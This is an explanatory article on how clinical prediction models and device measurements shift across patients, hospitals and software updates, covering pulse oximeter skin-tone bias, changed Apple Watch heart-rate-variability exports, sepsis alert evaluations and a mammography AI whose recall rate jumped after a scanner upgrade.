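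The EquiOx study included 631 patients, all treated in intensive care at one San Francisco hospital (American College of Cardiology, *EquiOx*, 2025). Oximeters there often gave lower oxygen saturations than arterial blood tests, and the college's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that this underestimate was smaller in patients with darker skin. The smaller average error would be expected if dark skin pushed readings up and most patients had plenty of oxygen, so it does not necessarily mean that oximeters perform better on darker skin. According to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, only 14% of the patients had dark skin, and one of the investigators called for larger studies with more dark-skinned patients and more measurements at low saturations.

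The English figures have limits too. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the bias worse, so the devices might do better on people at home. The team didn't test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. Only 16% of the arterial measurements were at or below 92%, and estimates for the most severe cases were imprecise.

### A severity score built on the readings

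An error in a reading doesn't always change a decision. A study of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, examined the effects of such errors beyond the reading itself. Sleep clinics commonly count a disturbed breath only if SpO₂ drops by at least four percentage points, and they grade the disease by the number of these events per hour.

Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham tested this rule in two existing American cohorts. They identified events from airflow, which doesn't depend on an oximeter, then checked how many met the four-point rule. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. A score based on the heart's response to each event showed no comparable gap.

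A difference of this size can change a diagnosis. If a patient has 18 qualifying events an hour and the oximeter misses a fifth of them, the score falls to about 14, which is below the cutoff of 15 that clinics usually use to separate mild from moderate disease.

To cause this, the oximeter's error has to grow as oxygen falls, because a constant error would cancel out when the clinic subtracted the lowest reading from the starting one. The 2024 review did find larger overestimates at lower saturations. If an oximeter reads one point too high at the start of an event and two points too high at the lowest reading, a true drop of 4.5 points appears as 3.5 and doesn't count.

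The study did not compare the readings with arterial blood, so it can't rule out that Black participants' oxygen really fell less during each event. But the oxygen-based scores were also worse predictors of risk. Among Black participants in both cohorts, the heart-rate score was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association.

This is evidence that a clinical score fails, whereas the comparisons with arterial blood show only errors in an input and in the decisions of anyone who follows a fixed threshold. None of these studies ran a machine-learning model. A model that predicts deterioration from SpO₂ would tend to rate a patient with dark skin as safer than an equally ill patient with light skin, but it might partly compensate by using breathing rate and heart rate. If developers trained a model to predict the oxygen-based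 apnoea score itself, the score would be a proxy label whose errors depend on the patient.

### The FDA's guidance and the newer devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. An analysis described in Sleep Review found that only 25% of clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A manufacturer might have run such tests without mentioning them, but a hospital choosing an oximeter could not tell from the summary.

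In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Martin and colleagues report that, under the main recommendations, a manufacturer would test at least 150 people, take 20 to 24 pairs of measurements from each, and record skin tone both by eye and with an instrument. It would then have to show that the device's bias varied little with skin tone. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA also wants manufacturers to check oximeters already on the market and submit the results.

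Martin and colleagues think the proposed limit may be too loose. At the saturations they studied, a device could pass with a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin. That is about the largest difference they found in any of their five devices, and all five missed many more cases in patients with dark skin.

The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. The FDA has put finalising it on its second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The international standard has already been revised. The previous edition called for measurements from only ten people and had no requirements on skin tone. ISO published the new edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April, and its contents list, published by the German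 standards body DIN, includes an annex on bias related to pigmentation.

Manufacturers have announced improved devices. Philips (2026) says that the accuracy of its new sensor varied by less than 0.5% between groups with light and dark skin. Medical Economics (2025) reports early results from a trial by Masimo, another manufacturer, that showed similar performance across skin tones. Both results come from the companies' own studies. The Philips figure also comes from desaturation studies, in which researchers lower people's blood oxygen under controlled conditions. Such studies usually use healthy volunteers, and *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* points out that tests on healthy volunteers can't show how a device performs when blood flow to the hands is poor.

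Even a more accurate oximeter changes a model's input. Medtronic announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its new processor, which uses characteristics of the patient and the sensor to calculate SpO₂ from the light signals. If it works as the company says, its readings for patients with dark skin should be more accurate than those of older devices. A model trained on the older readings may have learned to associate a reading of 95% in some patients with a fairly high risk, so it could overestimate the risk for patients whose 95% reading is now correct.

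### One Apple Watch, exported twice

Changing oximeters involves a purchase, but the manufacturer of a consumer wearable can change the calculation on a device the patient already owns, and can sometimes change past readings as well.

JP Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard, came across an example in heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. Researchers use it to study how the nervous system controls the heart, including in psychiatric disorders. One common measure is the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the result is 54 milliseconds. If a watch misses the beat between the second and third intervals, it records one interval of 1,640 milliseconds, and the result rises to 820 milliseconds. The software therefore needs rules for detecting missed beats, and a small change in those rules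 can change the output greatly.

Onnela's collaborator Hassan Dawood had worn an Apple Watch since December 2018 and exported its heart-rate variability data in September 2020 and again in April 2021. Onnela described the comparison on the blog of Beiwe, his group's platform for collecting data from phones and wearables. The two files had 640 days in common, with data missing for only 18, and should have been identical for those days.

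| Daily heart-rate variability over the same period | First export | Second export |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (ms) | 52 | 55 |
| Variance (ms²) | 1,240 | 572 |

The correlation between the two versions was only 0.67. Onnela attributes this to changes in the company's algorithms over time, which is plausible, but he inferred it from the output. The data came from one person, and the third-party app Dawood used to export them might also have changed between the two dates. Without a reference measurement, such as an electrocardiogram, the comparison can't show which version was more accurate. It is good evidence that the input changed, but nobody ran a model on the two files to see whether its predictions got worse.

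### What a silent update does to a model

The figures allow a rough estimate of the possible effect. If a model learned from the first export to flag any day on which a person's variability was more than one standard deviation (35 milliseconds) below average, its cut-off would be 17 milliseconds. In the second export, 17 milliseconds is 1.6 standard deviations below average, so the model would probably flag far fewer days, even though the wearer's heartbeats were the same.

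Moving the cut-off would solve only part of the problem. The correlation between the two versions is 0.67, so the best linear conversion from the first to the second explains 45% of the variance. Some days that are unusual in one version are not unusual in the other, and rescaling cannot correct this.

If a software update changes a calculation only from the day of the update, a patient's record contains a sudden change that looks like a change in health. In an antidepressant trial, people whose watches updated halfway through might seem to have responded to the drug. Patients also install updates at different times, so on any given day a model may receive values calculated by both the old and new versions.

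If the manufacturer also recalculates old data, as seems to have happened here, the history looks consistent, so the update is harder to notice and a hospital may not know about it. But researchers can no longer download the data on which they trained the model. A hospital that tests the model on newly exported history is using values that weren't available on the days in question, so the results may be better or worse than the model's performance in use.

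Like Apple, other developers often keep their calculations private. *Decoding Heart Rate Variability Apps*, published by JMIR Publications, describes an audit of 206 apps, many of which combine several measurements into a single score. The basic measures of variability have wide support in the scientific literature, but the apps often obscured how they derived the combined scores.

### The case for summaries

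Manufacturers have good reasons to supply summaries. The signal from a watch on a moving wrist is noisy, and the manufacturer knows the sensor best. Apple (2024) explains that its estimates of calories burned can combine heart rate with acceleration, rotation, elevation and location, and that the software prioritizes different signals for different kinds of exercise. Few hospitals could reproduce these estimates from the raw signals, and most doctors would rather have one usable number.

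Raw data also use up storage and battery. A motion sensor that records three directions 50 times a second, with two bytes for each value, produces about 26 megabytes a day for the watch to store and transmit, while one activity score per minute comes to 1,440 numbers a day. Summaries can also protect privacy. For example, a watch can use someone's location to estimate the calories burned on a run and then share only the calories.

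These arguments are strong for someone who wants to know whether they are getting fitter, but weaker for research. Onnela prefers raw data partly because he can then apply the same algorithm to iPhone and Android users. He also points out that many manufacturers' algorithms have never been validated. According to 9to5Mac, he usually chooses research-grade devices that supply raw data.

Manufacturers can provide summaries without keeping the calculation secret. ActiGraph makes activity monitors that many health studies use. Its software filters the acceleration signal and adds it up over a fixed period to produce "activity counts". The exact method was proprietary for years, but the company has since published it. Researchers can now calculate the counts themselves, but only if they kept the raw acceleration data. They can use the same version of the method for every participant and apply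 it to raw data from other manufacturers' sensors.

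## Sepsis alerts evaluated on hospital records

Researchers can check an oximeter against arterial blood, but sepsis has no equivalent test. A blood culture can show bacteria, and another test can show that the kidneys are failing, but neither shows that the infection caused the damage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses chart review by a physician as the standard, but most large studies label patients with a rule that a computer can apply to the record.

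### One patient, several onset times

Researchers most often use the Sepsis-3 rule, a consensus definition from 2016. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing. Researchers infer suspicion of infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. US hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care on a measure called SEP-1. Computer versions of SEP-1 typically look for two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, and one sign of organ dysfunction at about the same time.

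The 70-year-old man with the urinary infection shows how far these labels can differ. Suppose his organs were healthy before he fell ill.

| Time | Event | Label that puts the onset here |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | He arrives with a fever, a racing pulse and a systolic blood pressure of 86 | SEP-1 |
| 09:00 | A doctor orders blood cultures and a lactate test | Sepsis-3, timed from the first sign of suspicion |
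| 09:30 | A nurse gives the first antibiotics | None |
| 14:00 | A blood test shows that his kidneys are working less well | Sepsis-3, timed from the rise in SOFA |
| A week later | A coder enters a sepsis code | None, because the code covers the whole stay |

The low blood pressure is worth one SOFA point, and the kidney result adds the second. Both ways of timing Sepsis-3 are in use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) counts from the culture or antibiotics, while *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues) counts from the rise in SOFA. An alert at 11:00 would be three hours early if onset is the rise in SOFA, two hours late if it is the culture or antibiotics, and three hours late under SEP-1. It would also be useless, since the man received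 antibiotics at 09:30.

Sepsis-3 labels also depend on what the doctor orders. If the doctor had missed the infection and ordered neither cultures nor antibiotics, this man would count as a patient without sepsis, however ill he became.

To measure how much the choice of label matters, Dutta and colleagues ran a sepsis model in nine hospitals around Boston without showing doctors its scores, and evaluated it against three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits. The third was the Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for counting cases. It requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. The last two columns use thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

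| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model, patients and hospitals were the same throughout, so these differences come from the labels. The AUC was highest for SEP-1, even though the model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. But more of the model's alerts were false under SEP-1, partly because that definition counts fewer than half as many cases. The team reviewed only 35 charts, too few to show which definition identifies sepsis most accurately.

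### An onset that may come too late

Even an accurate prediction of Sepsis-3 may not help a doctor decide when to treat. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions of eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that predicted that onset three or four hours ahead would therefore alert them after they had started treatment.

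However, a seven-hour lag can't be typical of all sepsis. At two of the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of arriving, so nobody at the hospital could have treated them seven hours earlier. The survey may also overstate the lag, because every case turned out to be sepsis and clinicians reading about a patient on paper do no harm by choosing antibiotics too readily. The survey is good evidence that the label can lag behind a doctor's judgement, but eight cases are too few to say by how much.

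### The dispute over Epic's first model

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018. The model adds up weighted facts from a patient's record to give a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, which they described as substantially worse than Epic had reported.

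The hospital's alert threshold was a score of six. Physician's Weekly (2021) reports that the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients at this threshold but missed 67% of those with sepsis. According to Dutta and colleagues, only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of these patients with sepsis promptly. Of all the patients with sepsis, only 7% were flagged and had not received timely antibiotics.

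Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also denied that the model was secret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about the model's accuracy and training on a website.

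In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. He didn't think Epic's own analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. He said that definition relied on billing codes alone. The Michigan team had used a definition based on SEP-1.

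It isn't entirely clear what label Epic used. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, write that the company classified patients by their lactate values. If Epic did use billing codes, that would help explain the disagreement, because billing codes don't show whether an alert came before or after treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a study at another hospital that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. But that study's patients were different too, so the label may not explain the whole disagreement.

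### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of timing on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 4.9% met either the SEP-1 or the CDC definition of sepsis. They assigned each stay the highest score the model had produced up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

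| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The difference between the first two rows could explain much of the dispute with Epic. The same model, tested on the same patients with the same label, has an AUC of 0.87 if late predictions count and 0.62 if they don't, so timing alone can produce a large gap. An evaluation based on billing codes would tend to give a result like the first row's, though this doesn't establish how Epic did its test.

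The last row matters most to a doctor. Only 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the rate among all patients, so an alert gave almost no information about whether a patient had sepsis.

The orders in that row were for antibiotics, blood cultures, lactate tests and intravenous fluids. All are proxies for a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, and in 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already decided to treat the patient.

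Suppose an antibiotic order adds four points to the score, and the alert goes off at six. A patient whose vital signs are worth three points then gets no alert until someone orders antibiotics, so the same formula behaves differently at different hospitals. If doctors order antibiotics within an hour, the alert comes after an hour. If they wait four hours for test results, it comes after four hours, even though the longer delay makes an early warning more valuable. A hospital that routinely gives antibiotics before operations will get alerts for surgical patients who have no infection.

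National policy can influence these habits too. Kamran and colleagues point out that SEP-1 gives American hospitals an incentive to treat early. A model trained on those hospitals' orders may work differently in a country without such a measure.

It is harder to say how much of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from the model's reliance on orders, because predictions made earlier in a stay are also based on less information. At the first suspicious order, the record of a typical patient with sepsis contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51.

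So performance fell by 0.09 for a model without access to the orders, and by 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of what the orders contributed. It may be too low, because nurses probably check a patient more closely once a doctor is worried, and the simple model's inputs could reflect that. Still, most of the fall in the Epic model's performance seems to come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early.

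Ostermayer and colleagues found similar timing problems in two Houston emergency departments, using the Sepsis-3 definition on 145,885 visits. The model's median warning time was zero minutes. It flagged 41% of the patients who had sepsis at any point in their visit, but its sensitivity was only 15% for sepsis within six hours of the alert.

### Epic's second model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

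That study covered 227,091 visits at four health systems, each with its own retrained copy, and used Sepsis-3 as the label. The second version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The second version therefore seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

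Doctors at these hospitals could see the alerts, which weakens the evaluation. If a doctor responds to a false alarm by ordering a culture and antibiotics, the patient meets half of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient's SOFA score also rises, the false alarm counts as a success. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced. They also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

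The Boston study avoided the problem that visible alerts create. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant decline in performance when they counted only predictions made before treatment. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the precision of the alerts, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could occur if this cutoff also changed which patients were in the analysis, so the result is hard to interpret. It leaves open the possibility that the second version still benefits from a doctor's suspicion.

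Neither study tests transport, since each health system had retrained the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the version without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations in three other Boston-area hospitals. With one score per stay, its AUC was 0.86, within the range for the retrained copies. This suggests that retraining may not be the main reason for the improvement over the first version, although the patients and the exact definition of onset were different.

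### Differences between patients

The second version performed better at some of the four health systems than at others, and differences between their patients probably explain much of the variation.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
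| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral hospitals, where more patients have complicated illnesses and more sepsis begins after admission. Wong and colleagues suggest that such cases are harder to predict. They cite an earlier study of the first version in nine hospitals as evidence that performance depends on how complex the cases are and how common sepsis is. But the four health systems also differ in how often they order cultures or blood counts, so case mix may not be the whole explanation.

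The different scores in the fourth row are a practical problem whatever the cause, because a threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch far fewer at Michigan.

The effect of case mix is clearer in the Boston data, because the hospitals shared one model and one label. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and patients with minor problems such as a sprained ankle are easy to rank below those with sepsis. For example, if 70% of patients go home, a model that ranks a patient with sepsis above 95% of them and above 75% of those who stay has an overall AUC of 0.89. A hospital that wanted alerts only for its wards would get an AUC of 0.75.

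Inputs can also be less informative in some departments of a hospital than in others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a cohort in which a team of experts confirmed each case of sepsis as it happened. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. But in some of the nine departments, common markers of infection, such as the white cell count, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from other patients, although lactate did in every department.

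### One model, several scoring methods

A sepsis model may produce hundreds of scores during one stay, and researchers disagree about which ones to count. Tuttle and colleagues first compared sepsis patients' highest scores in the eight hours before sepsis with other patients' highest scores in the whole stay, which gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the average AUC was 0.62 for the same model and patients. At the suggested threshold, the first method gave six false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24.

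They also simulated a hospital that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress the alert that a patient needs a few hours later.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that taking the highest score per patient makes a model look too good. Do and colleagues find that it can also make a model look worse, because patients who stay longer are more likely to get a high score by chance. If a score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold in any hour for reasons unrelated to sepsis, and the hours are independent, it will have crossed the threshold for 5% of patients after five hours and 58% after 86 hours. Real scores change slowly, so the actual effect is smaller.

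The two findings are compatible. At Tufts, patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. In the intensive care units that Do and colleagues studied, patients without sepsis were scored over longer periods than patients with sepsis were before onset. When Do and colleagues cut the records of patients without sepsis to comparable lengths, the AUC by this method rose by 0.08 in their Berlin data.

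This may also have affected Kamran and colleagues' results at Michigan. Patients with sepsis there met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while those without it stayed a median of 86 hours. If the researchers took the highest score from the entire stay for patients without sepsis, the comparison was unfair to the model. That might explain why the AUC fell below 0.5, which would otherwise mean the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

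Do and colleagues also moved a model between countries. It was trained on intensive care records from an American hospital, where its AUC was 0.84, and they applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in Berlin, where its AUC was 0.67. The scoring method was the same in both places, so it can't explain the fall. With a single prediction six hours before onset, the AUC in Berlin was 0.61.

Several other things changed at once. The Berlin records had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. About a quarter of the American sepsis cases had less than three days of antibiotics on record and would not have met that rule. The model's inputs also included markers showing which measurements were missing, and these reflect each hospital's testing habits. Sepsis was also almost twice as common in Berlin. The fall of 0.17 is a realistic warning to a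 hospital that plans to import such a model, but nobody can say how much each cause contributed to it.

### Sepsis Watch and a model for children

Some sepsis models have kept a high AUC at new hospitals. Duke University's Sepsis Watch calculates a risk score every hour from information such as age, vital signs and medication, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.96, and they concluded that it transfers well to different places and populations.

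This is strong evidence that a sepsis model doesn't have to fail when it moves. But such models usually do best in emergency departments, as the Boston data show. Precision averaged over all thresholds was between 0.18 and 0.25 at the four sites, close to the 0.24 for Epic's second version in Boston, so false alarms may be just as common. Because medication is one of its inputs, Sepsis Watch also needs to be tested, like Epic's model, on only the predictions made before a doctor's first order.

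A model can also help even if it is less accurate than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an alert for nurses in two children's emergency departments. Once the researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of alerts, the model performed worse than the vendor had reported. They cite local workflows, documentation habits and patient populations as reasons published results may not carry over to other sites.

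When the alert went off, staff held a short meeting about the child. After the alert was introduced, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average and their first antibiotics 10 minutes sooner, though the change in antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. Thirty-day mortality fell from 6% to 4%, which could be due to chance. The study compared care before and after the alert was introduced, so other changes in care might also have contributed. The meetings may have sped up treatment more than the model's accuracy did.

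Changes in the label can also distort before-and-after studies. Dutta and colleagues describe one, by Cull and others, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. The study identified patients by billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that the hospital may simply have started to recognise milder cases. Suppose a hospital codes 100 severe cases a year, and 20 of those patients die. If the alerts lead it to code another 50 mild cases, one of whom dies, mortality among coded patients drops from 20% to 14% even though the alerts saved no lives.

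## Image-reading models evaluated at new sites

Cancer is easier to label than sepsis because a pathologist can confirm it in a tissue sample, so when a cancer-detection model does badly at a new hospital, the labels are less likely to be the cause. One of the clearest cases comes from the breast screening service in Grampian, north-east Scotland, where researchers ran a commercial AI reader on three years of stored mammograms.

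### A software upgrade in Scotland

The AI reader was Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. It gives each woman's mammograms a score between 0 and 1, and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers tested it on 55,916 screens from April 2016 to March 2019, in which the service's own readers had found 450 cancers. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines.

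Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold of 0.1117 that Kheiron supplied, it recommended recalling 47.7% of them, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers and calibrated it on an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the newer one this service used.

The researchers gave Kheiron part of the data so it could choose a new threshold. At the threshold Kheiron first chose, 0.2938, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine had no upgrade during the study, and Mia didn't change.

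| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

(Mackenzie and colleagues, who seem to be describing this study, put the rise at about fourfold. The study's own estimate is about threefold.)

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for 1.7 and 0.4319 for 1.8. On the 45,444 screens that Kheiron hadn't used to choose the thresholds, Mia's recall rate was 13.0%, compared with 48.3% at the supplied threshold. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers, down from 298, so about 760 fewer women were recalled for each extra cancer missed. The first human reader flagged 261 of these cancers with a recall rate of 5.4%. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

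The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade caused the jump. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once, as well as the human reader's recall rate. But nobody processed the same raw images with both versions, as was done in the paired experiments described earlier. The upgrade also included several changes that could affect the images, so it's unclear from the study which of them mattered, or whether display processing was the cause.

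The upgrade explains only part of the problem. Just 10,256 of the screens came after it, so even if Mia had recommended recalling all of those women, it must also have recommended recalling at least 36% of the women screened before the upgrade. The supplied threshold was therefore far too low for these machines from the start, and the AUC showed neither this nor the effect of the upgrade.

### The same product on four manufacturers' machines

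A larger study of Mia had more reassuring results. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, tested it on 275,900 screens from three centres in England and one in Hungary, using thresholds fixed in advance. The table compares Mia's specificity in that study with the Grampian results.

| Centre | Machines | Mia | First human reader |
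|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Hologic | 89.2% | 95.0% |
| Nottingham | GE | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| Lincolnshire | Siemens | 89.9% | 96.4% |
| Hungary | IMS Giotto | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Grampian, supplied threshold | Hologic | 52.7% | 95.2% |
| Grampian, new thresholds | Hologic | 87.6% | 95.2% |

The three English centres used machines from three manufacturers but had almost the same specificity, so a preset threshold doesn't necessarily fail on unfamiliar equipment. But Leeds and Grampian had very different results even though both used Hologic machines. Leeds presumably had a different Hologic model, since nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions before the Grampian study. So it isn't enough for a hospital to know that a product "works on Hologic".

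Most of the English and Hungarian figures cover ten years, and an average over that long can hide a period of poor performance. If specificity were 93% for eight years and 76% for the two years after an upgrade, the average would still be 89.6%. Sharma and colleagues also report results for 2015 alone, which are within about one percentage point of the ten-year figures. A problem in 2015 is therefore unlikely, but one could have occurred in other years.

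The study's main result is weaker evidence of transport than it appears. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and another reader or a panel settles disagreements. Sharma and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Mia, and found that recall and cancer detection were at least about as good as before at every centre. But they had to reconstruct the decisions from old records, and if Mia flagged a woman whom both original readers had cleared, the simulation used the second reader's opinion and cleared her. Most of Mia's false alarms therefore couldn't cause a recall. A program that flagged half of all women would barely have raised the simulated recall rate, although it would have sent a huge number of cases to arbitration. With Mia, the share needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

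Kheiron employed many of the study's authors, though an outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis.

### Live use in Grampian

The Grampian service later tried a newer version of Mia in routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version read the mammograms of 10,889 women in 2023. Because of what had happened before, the team allowed no changes to the mammography machines during the study.

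By then the machines were running software version 1.10. Kheiron advised recalibrating, but there wasn't time to arrange this and get it approved, so the team used thresholds based on the old Grampian images. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women for recall, close to the earlier 13.0%. The thresholds seem to have worked reasonably well. However, the AI, the machine software and the women had all changed, and the effects could have partly cancelled out.

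Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had decided not to recall. Senior readers reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. In a simulation, the team also let Mia replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman didn't need recalling. Together, the two uses would have raised the number of cancers found by 10.4% and cut the number of human readings by up to 31%, with almost no change in recalls. The women's three-year follow-up is not yet complete, so nobody knows how many cancers both Mia and the human readers missed.

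De Vries and colleagues cite similar benefits elsewhere. A Swedish randomised trial detected one more cancer per 1,000 women with 44% less reading work, and a Danish programme had the same increase in detection while its recall rate fell by about a fifth. Both used other AI products. Like the Grampian trial, they show that an AI reader can work well in routine screening, but not that its threshold will still work after the next upgrade.

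### Chest X-rays that reveal their hospital

A model can also use differences between machines as clues to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The proportion labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

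They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together.

| Test images | AUC of the combined network |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.93 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.81 |
| NIH alone | 0.73 |
| Indiana | 0.82 |

Differences between the hospitals can explain why the AUC was higher for the two together than for either alone. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares in the combined set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH, so a model can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

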